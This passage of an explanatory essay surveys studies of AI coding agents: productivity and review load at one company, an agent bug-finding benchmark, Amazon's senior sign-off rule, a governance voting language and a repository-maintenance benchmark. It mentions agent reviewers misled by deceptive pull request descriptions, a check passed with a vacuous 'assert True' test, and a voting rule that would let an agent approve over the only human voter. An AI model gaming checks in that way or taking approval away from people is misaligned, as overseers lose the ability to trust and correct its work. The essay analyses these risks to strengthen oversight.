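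Scheduled agents, like any agent in a new session, also start without memory of earlier sessions. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, described one session that would follow a pull request and respond to comments and failed builds. According to the company's current documentation, every event instead starts a separate session. An agent reviewing the second version of a change therefore doesn't remember its objections to the first and has to find them on GitHub.

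### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when agents take over review. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

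Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This rise includes everything else that changed at the company. To estimate the part due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues in the same months. In simplified form, their main model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁Aᵢₜ + β₂ log(1 + Cᵢₜ)

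where yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests developer i opened in month t, αᵢ the developer's usual level and δₜ whatever affected everyone that month. Aᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and Cᵢₜ is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month. The fitted values are β₁ = 0.11 and β₂ = 0.025. Starting to use AI therefore goes with a jump of about 12%, and each doubling of accumulated lines with another 1.7% or so. At the usage levels of April 2026 the two add up to 1.46 times the earlier output.

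The second part of that estimate is weaker, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average adoption effects of 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant. AI probably raised output at this company, but by an uncertain amount, and conditions there were unusually favourable.

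The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was.

### Who reviewed the extra changes

The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. AI reviewers did much of the additional reviewing.

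| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times what it had been, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People did not review less in absolute terms. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

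Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all pull requests fell back sooner because more of them were merged without such comments. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

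### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after the mandate than before. If lenient review had let through many changes that failed immediately, that share should have risen. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it reasonably supports that narrow claim.

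If the share of changes that are reverted stays constant, the number of failures still grows with the number of changes. A company that reverts 62 of 3,100 changes has the same revert rate as one that reverts 20 of 1,000, but its customers see about three times as many breakages. At the company in the study, AI use had by April 2026 increased reverts per developer to an estimated 1.4 times what they would otherwise have been, and pull requests of all kinds to 1.8 times.

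A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to one change and decide to undo that change rather than repair it. When changes pile up quickly, later work may depend on the faulty one, which makes a repair easier than a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without access to the company's bug tracker, the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They found that developers opened no more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change than their generally higher activity would explain.

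The merge rate is even harder to interpret, because a lenient reviewer merges more pull requests. The paper describes it as "essentially flat", but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Neither rate reflects code that works but is hard to change, since nobody reverts a pull request because an agent added a fifth copy of a function.

### Cursor in open-source projects

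*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, measured the code itself. It examined 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, using the first commit of a Cursor rule file as the date of adoption.

Projects that adopt a new tool are often growing anyway, so the researchers needed to know what these projects would have done without it. For each one they looked for three similar projects in the same programming language that had not adopted Cursor, matching on six months of activity, which gave them 1,380 projects for comparison. From these, and from the adopters' own months before adoption, they built a model that predicts each project's figures without Cursor. The estimated effect is the average of

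Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ(0)

over all adopters' months after adoption, where Yᵢₜ is the actual figure for project i in month t and Ŷᵢₜ(0) the prediction. Before adoption the two groups followed similar paths, which makes the comparison more credible, although a change such as a new full-time developer could still coincide with the switch to Cursor.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as predicted and made 55% more commits. This gain had disappeared by the third month, but warnings from an automatic code checker and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, stayed higher than predicted. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, warnings were 30.3% higher than predicted and complexity was 41.6% higher. Duplicated code did not rise significantly.

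Much of the increase in warnings comes from there being more code. Once the researchers controlled for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Complexity also seemed to slow later work, but not by enough to explain why the gain vanished. In the researchers' model, complexity would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor, but they can't tell this from the rule files.

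The tools were also much older than those at the company. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent mode became the default only in February 2025, so the brief gain in speed is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The company's developers, who had newer models and an employer urging them on, kept getting faster for at least nine months. Newer models may also write simpler code, but the company study didn't measure complexity, so it can't show that the problem has gone away. The company's code could have become 40% more complex while its revert rate stayed flat, which would be consistent with both studies.

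### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents review code. They collected 1,000 real bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They then had agents review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found only afterwards.

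The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had found 47.7%. The Opus 5 agent cost an average of $2.97 per review, so reviewing the 44 monthly pull requests of an average developer at the company above would cost about $130.

Adding the bugs that human reviewers had caught brings the total to 82.1%. Human reviewers score exactly half on this test because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after the merge, so their score doesn't show what share of all bugs people catch. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. The 82.1% assumes that people would keep reviewing as carefully if an agent also reviewed the change, which the silent approvals give some reason to doubt. The test counts only known bugs found, so it provides little information about false alarms.

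Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further bugs from two very large repositories at one company, where the reviewer more often needed to know about code outside the change. Larger changes were also harder. Even with the best model, agents ran code in fewer than a tenth of their steps. In some failures, they had believed a misleading pull request description or code comment.

Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching serious bugs. A company that replaces written human comments with AI review may therefore lose some protection against the kind of complexity that grew in the Cursor projects, and its revert rate is unlikely to reflect the loss.

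### Amazon's sign-off rule

Amazon instead asked for more human review. In March 2026 its shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or check prices. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also named new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established" as a contributing factor.

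*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff to attend the meeting, which is normally optional. He told them that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

Amazon called the meeting "part of normal business". It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools directly and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The company had responded similarly to reports about two outages at its cloud business in December 2025. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that Amazon called those outages "extremely limited" and has tended to treat such cases as access problems. There is too little public information to tell how much AI contributed. But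 Amazon's explanation is compatible with its new rule, since a second engineer might also stop a colleague from acting on a mistake that has nothing to do with the code.

The rule depends on senior engineers having time to review. If five colleagues each produced 44 pull requests a month, as at the company in the study, a senior engineer signing off on their work would have to read about ten every working day on top of other work. This would probably lead to more silent approvals. Someone also has to identify which changes are AI-assisted. Projects disagree about whether to record that, and where agents write 90% of the changes, the label no longer helps a senior engineer decide which ones deserve attention. A rule based on what a change could break, such as anything that touches checkout, would make better use of the same hours.

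### Writing down who may decide

Amazon has a rule about who approves what, but *Towards Automated Governance* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues, 2025) checked 25 of the most popular software projects on GitHub and found that only 24% explain who accepts code and how. Only two projects covered all four topics it looked for, which also included how long a review takes and how to become a contributor.

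One proposal is a small formal language in which a project can write its decision rules, with a program that enforces them on GitHub. A policy specifies the kind of decision, the people and agents who take part, the voting method and the deadline. Votes can have different weights. For agents, a project can also record how much autonomy they have, how well they can explain a decision and how much confidence it has in them. The program collects reviews as votes and, when the deadline passes, merges the change or leaves it unmerged.

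In the paper's example, the maintainers are two people, Joe and Paul, and an agent named Mike. The policy accepts a change if 40% of the votes are in favour within ten days, and it excludes Paul, so only Joe and Mike vote. Joe's vote has a weight of 0.7. The example gives Mike a confidence of 0.8 but no weight. Mike's vote is 53% of the total if it counts as 0.8, and 59% if it counts as 1. Both shares are above 40%, so Mike could approve a change even if Joe, the only person voting, objected.

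The example illustrates the syntax, and the researchers probably didn't intend this result. Still, anyone can find the problem by doing the sum, which is the best argument for writing rules in this form. If the policy had been a paragraph in a contributor guide, the project might have discovered the problem only after the agent had merged something. The language is still a prototype, and no project has tested whether using it improves decisions. It also can't determine how much weight an agent should have.

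### Agents as maintainers of the checks

A project might also ask agents to improve the procedures they carry out. *SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 real repositories. The agent is asked to make the repository easier to use and maintain without changing what the software does, and it gets no list of defects. The evaluation covers six areas: tests and automatic builds, code quality checks, documentation, structure, a reproducible environment, and the security of dependencies (the outside packages a project relies on).

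Two language models score each area from 1 to 5 before and after the agent's work, using the results of commands run on both versions. The improvement in an area is

(score after − score before) / (5 − score before),

so going from 2 to 4 counts as 2/3, and a repository's result is the average over its areas. Ten models worked on the 22 public repositories. Their average improvement ranged from 0.0568 to 0.5760. They broke existing behaviour in between 0% and 23% of cases.

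Part of the 0.5760 score is easy to get. The researchers wrote a fixed template of files and added it to ten repositories without looking at them, and it scored 0.272. Its gains came almost entirely from tests, quality checks and documentation. In one repository, its only test was the line "assert True", which passes whatever the software does, and a lint check still found 117 errors. The template did not improve the reproducible environment or the dependencies in any of the ten repositories, so gains in those areas are a better sign that an agent has understood the project.

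The breakage rate is probably too low because it relies on tests of what the software did before the agent's changes, and those tests can miss faults. When the researchers tried mutation testing, the method Gorman recommends, the tests detected the planted faults in only 24 of the 60 repositories. In the other 36, an agent could have broken something without the evaluation detecting it. The average improvement also excludes runs known to have broken something, which makes a careless model look better than it is. Two of the leading models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, improved repositories by similar amounts when neither broke anything, but Kimi-K3 did better once failures were counted.

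A maintainer reviewed a sample of the changes that had passed the behaviour tests and found them useful, so agents can do some of this work. The "assert True" test shows why someone should look at what a new check detects before the project relies on it.

### When one agent writes and another reviews

Suppose a project's AGENTS.md says that all prices are in dollars, which was correct until the shop began selling in Japan. One agent writes a discount feature that follows the rule. A second agent reviews the change against the same file and finds that it complies. The two steps look independent in the log, but both agents relied on the same false rule. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents writing code usually followed such a file. Nobody has run the same test on reviewers, but some have trusted misleading descriptions, which suggests that reviewers would be vulnerable too.

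Adding more reviewers has limited benefit because agents tend to miss the same things, as Aliabadi's repeated audits did. When Yang and colleagues had several agents work on one review, detection improved by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. A reviewer is more useful if it has evidence that the writer did not use, such as results from an older version of the program or the customer's original request.

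Agents can't be held responsible for their work, and the records may name the wrong person. Everything a Claude Code scheduled task does on GitHub appears under its owner's name. If Ana's task writes the discount feature and Ben's task approves it, the history will show that Ana proposed the change and Ben accepted it, even though neither has read it. The Purdue engineer did not inspect his agents' code either, but he had set every goal and check himself, so the system was clearly his. In Ana and Ben's case, a third colleague who left last year may have written the rule about dollars.

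A project can avoid some of this confusion by giving agents their own accounts and naming a person responsible for each scheduled task. A person should also approve every change to the instruction file, the checks and the merge permissions, even if agents merge ordinary code without approval. These changes are far less common than ordinary ones, and a mistake in one affects everything the agents do afterwards.

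He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. A project could also have people read a random sample of that code. As with Aliabadi's replays, finding no serious fault in about 300 changes would be enough to show that such faults are rare. At the company in the study, which has hundreds of developers, this would take less than one extra review per developer.
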